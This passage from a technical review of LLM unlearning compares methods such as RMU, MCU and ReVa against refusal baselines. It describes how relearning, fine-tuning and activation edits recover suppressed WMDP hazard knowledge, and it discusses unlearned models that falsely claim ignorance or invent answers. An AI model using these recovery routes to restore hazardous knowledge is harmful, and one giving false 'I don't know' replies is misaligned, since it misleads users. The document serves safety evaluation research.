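Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical explanation. They identify the directions along which a model's activations on the forget set vary most, and find that unlearning mainly changes the activations along these few directions. In a simplified model of training, retraining for t steps reverses the change along a direction with variance σ² by a share of about

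1 − exp(−c · σ² · t)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have reversed only about 3%. Their method, MCU, therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss.

They tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B by retraining on T and scoring on V. Besides RMU, they used MLP breaking, which pushes the outputs of the layers' fact-storing components away from their original direction:

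| Accuracy on V, after unlearning → after retraining on T | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 43.3% | 31.7% → 33.7% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
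| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Retraining recovered only 9% of the gap in biology with the best combination, compared with 62% with RMU. General damage doesn't explain the difference, since the best biology model scored 64.5% on MMLU, almost the same as the original's 65.1%, while the RMU model scored only 45.5%. Most of the improvement came from combining MLP breaking with CIR. Adding CIR to RMU alone lowered the biology score after retraining by just two points, so CIR's benefit depends heavily on the loss it modifies. MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

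These results are much better than those of 2024, but the main comparison includes neither a refusal baseline nor a model that was never taught the material. Its only reference point is chance, 25%, which may be too low. Sondej and Yang suspect that some WMDP questions are easy to guess. If so, a never-taught model would score above 25%, and the best cybersecurity result, 31.6%, could reflect either complete removal or a little remaining knowledge.

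A model may also recover little because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, therefore fine-tuned unlearned models on new tasks as well. They compared two ways of strengthening gradient difference on TOFU in Llama-3.2-3B. Both train the model to keep the answers suppressed during simulated relearning, but the first also penalises ordinary changes that any fine-tuning would cause:

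| Llama-3.2-3B | TOFU overlap after retraining | Accuracy on a new task, sorting news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Strengthened, ordinary changes penalised | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Strengthened, ordinary changes allowed | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The two strengthened models look almost equally resistant to relearning, but only one has lost some of its ability to learn. The study did not compare them with a model that was never taught the material. For its Llama experiments with gradient difference and RMU, it reports the same baseline scores as *Erase or Hide?*, so those scores don't independently confirm how easily the older methods fail.

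Among the methods that start from a trained model, only UNDO has matched a control model that was never taught the knowledge, and it did so in models of 100 million parameters. The tests of CIR and MCU on held-apart facts used models of eight or nine billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well their resistance would carry over to much larger models.

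## Can a trained "I don't know" be told from real ignorance?

Asking a model whether it knows the answer would be a simpler check than retraining it. A reply such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights, because it is accurate either way. "I don't know" is a factual claim about the model, and it is false if the knowledge is still there.

IDK fine-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to every question in the forget set, and the loss doesn't measure whether this is true. A false "I don't know" misinforms the user, though it isn't necessarily a lie, because the model can say it without intending to deceive.

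A model can refuse a question for safety reasons and still know the answer. Epifantsev and colleagues showed this with questions that a model usually refused but could answer by choosing a letter. Training a model to word its refusal as "I don't know" doesn't make the refusal better evidence of ignorance.

### Declining looks much the same inside the model, whatever the reason

If professed ignorance produced a distinctive pattern in a model's activations, researchers could look for it there. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for such a pattern using 213 sets of four matched questions. Each set has a question about something nonexistent or unknowable, a similar question that a model should refuse for safety or privacy reasons, and a harmless near-copy of each. They tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion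 parameters, and versions they had further trained to decline both kinds of question.

For each kind, they subtracted the average activations on the harmless copies from the average on the questions the models declined. The highest similarity between the two resulting directions at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79. Joad and colleagues had found similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between different kinds of refusal, possibly because their questions were less closely matched.

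A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from a model's activations also recognised refusals from ignorance, with an accuracy of about 80% to 86% (chance is 50%). A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with an accuracy of only 58% to 63%. The reason for declining became clear only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model commits to refusing before it specifies the reason. If so, an internal state that leads to "I don't know" mostly shows that the model is about to decline, and is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

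### What models do when they really don't know

A model that has never learned a fact often makes up an answer when asked about it. Yuan and colleagues examined replies from a TOFU retain model, which had never seen the forgotten authors. For example, the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa has a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother, but the retain model described the father as "a renowned makeup artist" and the mother as a research scientist. GPT-4o classified 74% of the model's replies about the forgotten authors as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

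Zephyr-7B behaves similarly on WMDP. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, the original model chose the correct option on 64.7% of the biology questions. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows roughly 53% of the answers. But when the researchers asked such questions without options, it declined or expressed uncertainty only 1.9% of the time. So the model almost never said "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, and there is little reason to expect it to do so after retraining without the hazardous papers.

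Training can make "I don't know" replies more common, but not reliably on the right questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to refuse questions that they had answered with hallucinations. The models refused only about 28% to 33% of the time when the hallucinations drew on their real associations with the subject. A model trained to refuse can therefore still answer when it doesn't know, as well as refuse when it does.

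Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should refer only to making a model practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. By that standard, IDK fine-tuning is a policy about what to output. They point out that a blanket refusal can reduce overlap with the correct answers to nearly zero while making the model less like the retrained one, which may still give partly correct replies. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, the retrained model's average overlap was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. A retrained model may even answer correctly and in full if the same fact also appears in the retained data.

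### Asking a second time

*Unlearners Can Lie* starts from a different ideal, in which an unlearned model has lost the knowledge and also admits it. The researchers tested nine methods on WMDP's biology questions. One was IDK+AP, and five were gradient-ascent methods, including NPO and SimNPO. The other three disrupt the model's activations or predictions: RMU; a variant called BLUR, meant to protect other abilities better; and a method by Yuan and colleagues that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens.

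The main measure is the rejection rate, the share of about 1,200 open questions that a model declines. A program identifies rejections by searching each reply for phrases typical of refusals or admissions of ignorance, and its classifications mostly matched those of GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies. Because both kinds of reply count as rejections, the rate doesn't distinguish between them. This matters for IDK+AP, whose training replies in this study were refusals.

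After a model has declined, a follow-up asks it to confirm that it doesn't know. The refusal counts as stable if the model confirms this or declines again. Multiplying the rejection rate by the share of stable refusals gives the rate after two rounds:

| Zephyr-7B, open biology questions | Declined at first | Declined in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
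| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Evenly spread predictions | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

(ReVa is the researchers' own method, described below.)

The model unlearned with RMU admitted ignorance only 1.4% of the time. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, it invented a description. The researchers call this dishonest, since it misleads the user. But the low rate is very weak evidence about what the weights contain, because the original model admitted ignorance just as rarely on the many questions it couldn't answer.

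IDK+AP failed in the opposite way, because its model declined to answer fairly often but still did well on multiple choice. In a second model, Llama-3-8B, IDK+AP raised the rejection rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.7%. Here the contrast between the two formats does reveal masked knowledge, as the researchers say.

The reply to the second question is harder to interpret. The model is asked only whether it is sure that it doesn't know, not for the answer to the biology question, so a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily regained any knowledge. If it was trained to refuse on safety grounds, "no" might even be the accurate reply.

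The results for RMU also suggest that stability doesn't correspond to how much knowledge remains in the weights. The researchers believe that RMU had already erased the knowledge. If they are right, the "I don't know" from the IDK+AP model built on top of it was accurate, yet the model kept to that reply only 41% of the time. With ReVa in place of IDK+AP, this rose to 75%. Both models started from RMU, so the difference probably comes from how each was trained to decline rather than how much knowledge remained.

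### Putting "I don't know" among the options

When researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to a multiple-choice test, several gradient-ascent models chose it very often, which looks like an admission of ignorance. To check, the researchers replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that had chosen E for its meaning should then stop choosing it.

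The gradient-ascent models mostly kept choosing option E when a sentence about the weather replaced "I don't know". In Llama-3-8B, NPO's model chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of the questions and the weather sentence on 71.1%. SimNPO's model chose each on 57.2%. These models were avoiding the letters A to D, regardless of the text of option E. They had also lost much of their other knowledge. On a separate test of world knowledge, NPO's version of Zephyr-7B answered only 53 questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original.

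In a further control, the researchers shuffled all five options, so that the special one could appear under any letter. A model that always picks E would then land on it about 20% of the time:

| Options in random order | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Gradient difference | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
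| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| IDK+AP | 22.4% | 19.6% |

The apparent admissions of ignorance disappeared. The original model distinguished "I don't know" from the irrelevant sentence better than the other five models did, although it had lost no knowledge.

The right-hand column also helps distinguish ignorance from disruption. Someone who knows no virology can still see that a remark about the weather doesn't answer a virology question, and the original model rarely chose it. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts should rarely choose it either. If it does so about as often as chance predicts, it probably isn't using the content of the options, which suggests disruption. RMU's 15.5% fits the earlier finding that it floods the activations with noise on this topic. IDK+AP's 19.6% is harder to explain, because this model could still pick correct answers in the ordinary test. It may often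 have not followed the required format, since its score for following instructions had fallen from 99% to 27%.

### ReVa

The researchers' own method, ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, tries to make an unlearned model decline steadily. It starts from a model that has already undergone RMU and trains it again with nearly the same loss. The random direction u gives way to a vector r that stands for refusal:

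L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·r‖²

To obtain r, the researchers gave the RMU model 20 questions that no model could answer, such as the number of neurons in a particular private person's brain, along with an instruction to say when it didn't know. They recorded its activations just before each reply and averaged them. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they didn't subtract the activations on questions the model could answer, so the vector may also contain whatever else the 20 prompts had in common, including the instruction.

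ReVa worked best at layer 18 of 32. That model declined 60.9% of the biology questions in the first round and 45.4% in both rounds. It scored 30.6% on WMDP's biology questions and 57.6% on MMLU, where the original model scored 58.5%. Training took six minutes, far less than IDK+AP. ReVa did better when applied on top of BLUR, and the model then repeated nearly all of its refusals in the second round.

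In a longer test with five rounds of reworded follow-up questions, the RMU and ReVa model's rejection rate fell steadily from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. The researchers describe this as a slower decline in honest behaviour and don't claim that ReVa holds up under long questioning.

When the researchers skipped RMU and applied ReVa directly to the original model, its accuracy stayed at 64.7% and it declined only 2.4% of questions. They conclude that aligning activations with refusal produces only superficial refusals unless RMU comes first, but this model hardly refused at all. The full method's low accuracy must therefore come mainly from RMU. ReVa changes what the model writes after RMU has disrupted its activations.

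Whether the new replies are true therefore depends largely on what RMU removed, and Łucki and colleagues' recovery tests suggest that it removed very little. ReVa's extra training may remove more, but *Unlearners Can Lie* can't show this because it reports no recovery tests of ReVa. The paper acknowledges that it used only WMDP and didn't study relearning attacks or adversarial fine-tuning in depth.

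The model also didn't say "I don't know" consistently across formats. With "I don't know" as option E, it chose that option on 7.2% or 3.2% of the questions (two of the paper's tables disagree), less often than RMU's model, which chose it on 8.8%. Part of the reason may be that an instruction to reply with a letter suppresses refusal, as Epifantsev and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. But if "I don't know" reflected a general recognition of missing knowledge, it should appear in both formats. Son and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation. The reason for declining emerged only near the final layer in their models, so a target taken from the middle of the network may capture the decision to decline without the reason for it.

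### Ranking the answers when refusal isn't allowed

Another approach is to disregard the model's "I don't know" and give it a multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues, who trained image-and-text models with separate losses for refusing and for suppressing the answer, did this with 120 four-option questions about invented people. They ranked the option letters by probability, so a model couldn't lower its score by declining to answer.

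They included two controls that, like Thaker and colleagues' safeguards, leave the weights unchanged. One was an instruction to reply "I don't know" to everything. The other was steering, which adds a refusal direction to the activations while the model runs. The table compares them with the full method, called FASD:

| Qwen3-VL-8B, forgotten people | Replied "I don't know" | Correct in normal use | Correct when forced to choose |
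|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Instruction | 100% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Steering | 92.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| FASD | 70.0% | 5.0% | 15.8% |

In normal use, the steered model's written replies showed no knowledge of these people. When it had to pick an answer instead of refusing, it was right 45.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance, so it still held knowledge that those replies had hidden.

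In the same controls, steering lowered the forced-choice score from 39.2 to 20.8 points above chance without changing the weights, so on this test too, a moderate drop in accuracy is no evidence that the knowledge was removed.

FASD's 15.8% is well below chance, and a score that low can also reveal the right answer. Chen and colleagues checked whether training had pushed the right answer to the bottom of the ranking. Its mean rank moved from 1.47 before unlearning to 2.63 after, close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

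The mean can mislead here, because a model that ranked half of the right answers first and the other half last would also average 2.5. The full counts are more convincing, with the right answer first 19 times, second 36 times, third 36 times and last 29 times. Even someone who knew these counts and always picked the model's second-ranked option would be right only 30% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. When the researchers moved each option through all four positions, average accuracy was 27.7%.

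These results are much closer to ignorance than those of the two controls, but they hold only for the photographs used in training. The benchmark also has a test set with altered photographs and reworded questions about the same people. On that set, the FASD model answered 40.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 60.8% before unlearning. Its open answers overlapped with the correct ones almost as much as before (0.33 against 0.35). Rewording the questions alone had not brought the knowledge back, so the altered photographs probably did. A model that had never learned about these people should do no better with altered photographs of them.

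Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the unlearned model to see whether the answers returned. The model had also learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest such facts are easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. FASD might therefore work less well on hazardous biology, even on questions in their original form.

### Is it enough that the model doesn't answer?

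A trained refusal may be enough for many products. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is valuable, and often sufficient when the aim is only to control what users see. A consistent refusal is clearly better for a patient than an invented description of Vioxx. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about privacy. If a model makes up facts about someone who asked to be forgotten, other people may believe them, and the person may have to reveal the truth to correct them. On these grounds, the RMU model's tendency not to say "I don't know" is a defect, and ReVa is an improvement.

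But this argument is about how a model should treat its users, and it doesn't show what knowledge the model has lost. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model or edit its activations, and the way it answers in conversation doesn't protect against that. *Unlearners Can Lie* describes stable refusal as necessary but not sufficient for honest unlearning. Stable refusal isn't necessary for removal, since a model retrained without the material would often guess.

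A benchmark that rewards "I don't know" will therefore rank a refusal-trained model that kept all the hazardous knowledge above a retrained model that never had it. A comparison with a retrained model has the opposite bias, so neither score can replace the other. The comparison penalises a developer who removes the knowledge and then trains the model to say it doesn't know, which is arguably the best outcome for users.

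A developer who hasn't shown that the knowledge is gone can train the model to reply "I can't help with that" instead of "I don't know". The refusal protects ordinary users about as well, and it stays true if a recovery test later recovers the answers.

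## How should a study run the refusal baseline?

Before the first experiment, researchers should decide what it would mean for unlearning to beat refusal. They might claim that ordinary users get fewer hazardous answers, that attackers have to work harder to restore the knowledge, or that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Each claim needs different evidence. Deeb and Roger recommend stating whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach.

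### Who might try to recover the knowledge?

Someone using a model on a company's website can change only what they type. Suppression is enough against such users if no realistic input undoes it, because the company keeps the weights and can add filters. The study should try direct questions, rewordings, other formats, follow-up questions and automated searches for text to add to the prompt. It should also use fine-tuning as a stress test, because in Che and colleagues' experiments fine-tuning nearly always recovered at least as much suppressed knowledge as the best added text. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand most inputs, though failing this test doesn't prove that a realistic input would work.

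Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Even harmless data can restore suppressed knowledge, so the study should fine-tune both models on typical customer tasks and on text from neighbouring subjects. The company can also reapply its safeguard after the customer's training, which is the setting Li and colleagues had in mind for RMU. A study of that arrangement should reapply the safeguard after fine-tuning, then test the final model with varied inputs and check that it can still do the customer's task. Suppression can be enough here only if it survives the customer's training or the company reliably reapplies it.

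Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them without limit, which O'Brien and colleagues call "the defining challenge" for the safety of open models. The same applies to a hosted model if its weights leak. Suppression that a short fine-tuning run can undo is not enough against someone who has the weights. Barez and colleagues warn that relying on a few measures can hide other ways of getting at the knowledge, so the study should run as many recovery tests as it can, including training on the forget set itself. Even a model that never learned the material will eventually learn it this way, so the study should report how much training the unlearned model needs to recover the knowledge and compare that with the refusal baseline and, if possible, a model that was never taught it.

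### Making the comparison fair

The unlearned model and the refusal baseline should start from the same model, train on the same forget and retain questions, and get the same amount of hyperparameter tuning. Fan and colleagues, for example, searched the same range of learning rates for all twelve of their methods. Researchers who try fifty settings for their own method and one for refusal are comparing their method with a poorly tuned baseline.

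The recovery tests need equal effort too. Deeb and Roger had to search more settings than usual to undo RepNoise, a defence against fine-tuning, but then recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Trying many settings and reporting the best inflates the result, so researchers should use some questions to choose the setting and report the score on others.

A study with enough resources should include two refusal baselines, the DPO recipe of Łucki and colleagues and IDK+AP. Only the DPO recipe trains against the correct answer, and the two gave very different results in earlier recovery tests.

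Training strength is harder to equalise. Stronger training usually lowers both hazardous knowledge and general ability, so a method can look better because the researchers applied it more forcefully. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, correct for this by mixing each altered model with the original:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_altered

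They choose the largest α, between 0 and 1, that preserves a set share of the original performance on the retain set. They then compare how much of the forget set each model can still reproduce. Their measure, extraction strength, is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. These are their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, where lower scores mean more forgetting:

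| Extraction strength after matching | Ten authors to forget | Twenty authors to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| IDK | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Before the correction, gradient ascent seemed to remove the most knowledge, because its models reproduced almost nothing about any author, whether meant to be forgotten or retained. After the correction, it had removed very little knowledge about the ten authors. RMU and the refusal baseline scored about the same with twenty authors. The matching was only approximate, since the models kept 85% to 95% of their original score on the retained authors.

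Mixing restores part of the original weights, so it is awkward to use in recovery tests. It is simpler to save several versions of each model during training and pick the pair with the closest general ability. *GRU* (2025) compares methods at three levels of preserved ability (85%, 90% and 95%), which makes it harder to pick the one level that favours a new method. Fan and colleagues varied the training settings and drew a curve of forgetting against general ability for RMU, SimNPO and DPO. RMU had the best trade-off as long as general ability stayed reasonable.

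General ability should include written work, because a model can do well on MMLU and still write gibberish. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in a single score:

S = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − chance)

Conversation quality makes up half of the general-ability component of this score. Gradient difference lowered biology accuracy to chance but scored only 0.17 out of 1, mainly because the resulting model could barely hold a conversation. The score helps spot broken models, but it doesn't replace matching because extra forgetting can offset extra damage.

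A damaged model can also appear to resist attempts to recover the knowledge. Fan and colleagues ranked IDK+AP above DPO on robustness, even though IDK+AP balanced forgetting and general ability poorly.

### Controls

As in Deeb and Roger's tests, researchers should give the original model the same fine-tuning and use its new score as the upper limit when they calculate the gap recovered. The lower limit is the score of a model that was never taught the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that harmless fine-tuning should not make such a model produce that material.

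For hazardous biology, researchers could apply RMU and refusal training to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and compare the resulting models with the filtered one. But the unfiltered model scores fairly low on biology, so there is less accuracy to remove. These models also lack the usual instruction training, so researchers would have to add it to every version before training any to refuse.

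Fine-tuning text that seems unrelated to the forgotten topic may still be close enough to help the model recover it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that shares its name with an unlearning method, found that more of the forgotten material tended to return when the fine-tuning text was more closely related to it. A study could fine-tune on maths, general science and general biology in separate runs. If a text also raises the never-taught model's score, it is probably teaching answers or test technique.

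When researchers remove a topic direction from the activations, they should repeat the test with random directions. A random direction usually carries very little of a model's activity, so removing it may do nothing even if the model is easy to disturb. A stricter control is a direction calculated the same way from questions on another subject.

A study should apply the same change to every question, as in Che and colleagues' tests, because a change tailored to one question can make the model choose the right letter even if it doesn't know the answer.

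Researchers should also have the model explain a sample of the correct answers it regained and some it never lost. Graders shouldn't know which model wrote each explanation. Replacing an answer option with an irrelevant sentence shows whether a low-scoring model still uses the content of the options. Testing on the WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues selected to resist multiple-choice shortcuts can show how much of a recovery comes from better guessing.

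### How large does a difference need to be?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the uncertainty in benchmark scores. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,273 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 1.28 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.5 points either way (1.96 standard errors). For the difference between two independent scores near 30%, the standard error is √2 times as large, and the interval extends about 3.6 points either way. In Łucki and colleagues' study, RMU scored 29.9% and the refusal baseline scored 27.9%. This 2.0-point difference is within the 3.6-point margin, so this calculation doesn't show that their accuracies differ.

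Pairing usually narrows the interval. Both models answer the same questions, and some questions are easy or hard for both. Comparing the models question by question cancels this shared difficulty:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. If r is 0.5 and both standard errors are 1.28 points, the interval for the difference shrinks from ±3.6 to ±2.5 points. Pairing helps little when both models are guessing, because their correct answers are then nearly uncorrelated.

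The interval is also too narrow because some WMDP questions depend on the same facts, so they are not fully independent. On other benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that allowing for this could make the standard error three times as large. Small test sets add uncertainty. Deeb and Roger's two runs, of 157 questions each, give an interval of up to 5.5 points either way. Written answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing questions and averaging several answers to each can reveal differences several times smaller.

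None of these intervals include the variation between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. A run with a different seed gives a different model and perhaps a different score. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), results from four seeds were close together at first and drifted apart as unlearning continued.

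The starting model also came from a training run with its own seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the two sources of variation. With I starting models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

(1/I) · (σ_start² + σ_unlearn² / J)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between starting models and 2 points between unlearning runs from the same model. Ten unlearning runs from one starting model give a mean score with a standard error of 3.1 points. Five starting models with one run each reduce it to 1.6 points, with half as many unlearning runs.

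Training a new starting model is feasible on TOFU, where Lanyon and colleagues trained one with one billion parameters in about ten minutes. On WMDP, it would require another pretraining run. Researchers can still repeat unlearning and refusal training with several seeds, and test more than one existing base model. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) is a good example of what to report. It compares SimNPO with and without an extra loss over three seeds, gives the average change in recovery and its spread, and notes that the change had the same sign every time.

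### What each measurement can show

| Measurement | What suppression predicts | What removal predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written refusal rate | High after refusal training, but often low after other methods | Close to a never-taught model's rate, which is often low | The wording of the prompt, or errors in detecting refusals |
| Letter probabilities | The correct letter often still ranks first | The correct letter ranks first about as often as chance predicts | Training against the correct letter, or a fixed preference for one letter |
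| Free-answer entailment | Low | Close to a never-taught model's score | Refusals and gibberish both count as forgetting |
| Logit lens | Correct answers may be readable in the middle layers | Near chance at every layer | Noise in early layers can hide knowledge that is still in the weights |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Much of the lost accuracy returns | No more improvement than in a never-taught model | Practice with the format, related text or general damage |
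| Retraining on some forgotten facts (T), testing on others (V) | Accuracy on V returns | Accuracy on V stays near a never-taught model's | Overlap between T and V, or facts hidden separately |
| Re-asking | More correct answers than repeated guessing would give | No more correct answers than repeated guessing would give | Extra chances to guess, or a model that rarely changes its answer |

Refusal rates near zero are hard to interpret. The detector in *Unlearners Can Lie* treats words such as "unclear" and sentences that open with "No" as signs of refusal, but both can appear in real answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that GPT-4.1-mini labeled as non-refusals, so a model that never refused could show a rate of about 2.3%. That is higher than the 1.4% the paper reports for RMU. The paper also tests models with and without an instruction to decline when unsure. Studies should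 report both rates, since a model may decline only because of the instruction.

Accuracy after re-asking should be compared with its own chance level. A model that guesses among four options and, when told it was wrong, guesses among the other three will be right 25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50% of the time. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), one form of re-asking raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to around 70%, where guessing would give 50%. RMU models gave more stable answers than gradient ascent and NPO models, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because RMU models also responded less to requests for a correction.

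### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to release a model openly and claim that their unlearning method is harder to undo than refusal. All the numbers in this example are invented. They save several versions of each model, choose a pair with nearly equal general ability, and fine-tune both on maths problems:

| | Base model | Refusal baseline | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
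| MMLU after fine-tuning | 58.0% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Biology before fine-tuning | 64.0% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Biology after fine-tuning | 65.0% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

A more heavily trained version of the unlearned model scored even lower in biology after fine-tuning, at 44.0%, but probably because the model was damaged. Its MMLU score was 43.0%, so it had kept 18 of the base model's 33 points above chance, or 55%. If the damage affected biology equally, this version could reach only about 47% with all its knowledge intact, so the researchers are right not to use it.

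Fine-tuning raised the base model's biology score by only one point, so practice explains little of the recovery. With the base model's 65.0% as the upper limit, fine-tuning recovered 25 points of a 34-point gap (74%) for the refusal baseline and 20 points of a 36-point gap (56%) for the unlearned model.

The researchers then compare the fine-tuned models question by question. Of the 1,273 questions, only the refusal baseline answers 210 correctly, and only the unlearned model answers 121 correctly. The difference is 89 questions, or 7.0 points. If b and c are the two counts, the paired standard error is

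√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This comes to 1.4 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.2 to 9.8 points. Treating the scores as independent would have given a wider interval, from 3.1 to 10.9.

Next, they repeat both kinds of training with four more seeds. After fine-tuning, the five refusal baselines score 56%, 54%, 55%, 57% and 58%, and the five unlearned models score 49%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 53%. The average difference is still 7.0 points, but variation between runs alone gives an interval from about 2.5 to 11.5 points. Including the uncertainty from the questions would widen it a little.

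The researchers can claim that their method was harder to undo than refusal in this test, on this base model. Training on maths problems restored 20 points of biology accuracy, so they can't claim that the method removed the knowledge. Graders also found sound reasoning behind 32 of 50 regained answers, compared with 33 of 50 answers that the model had got right throughout. The method is not a sufficient safeguard for an open release, since anyone with the weights could restore more than half of the lost accuracy without using any biology text.
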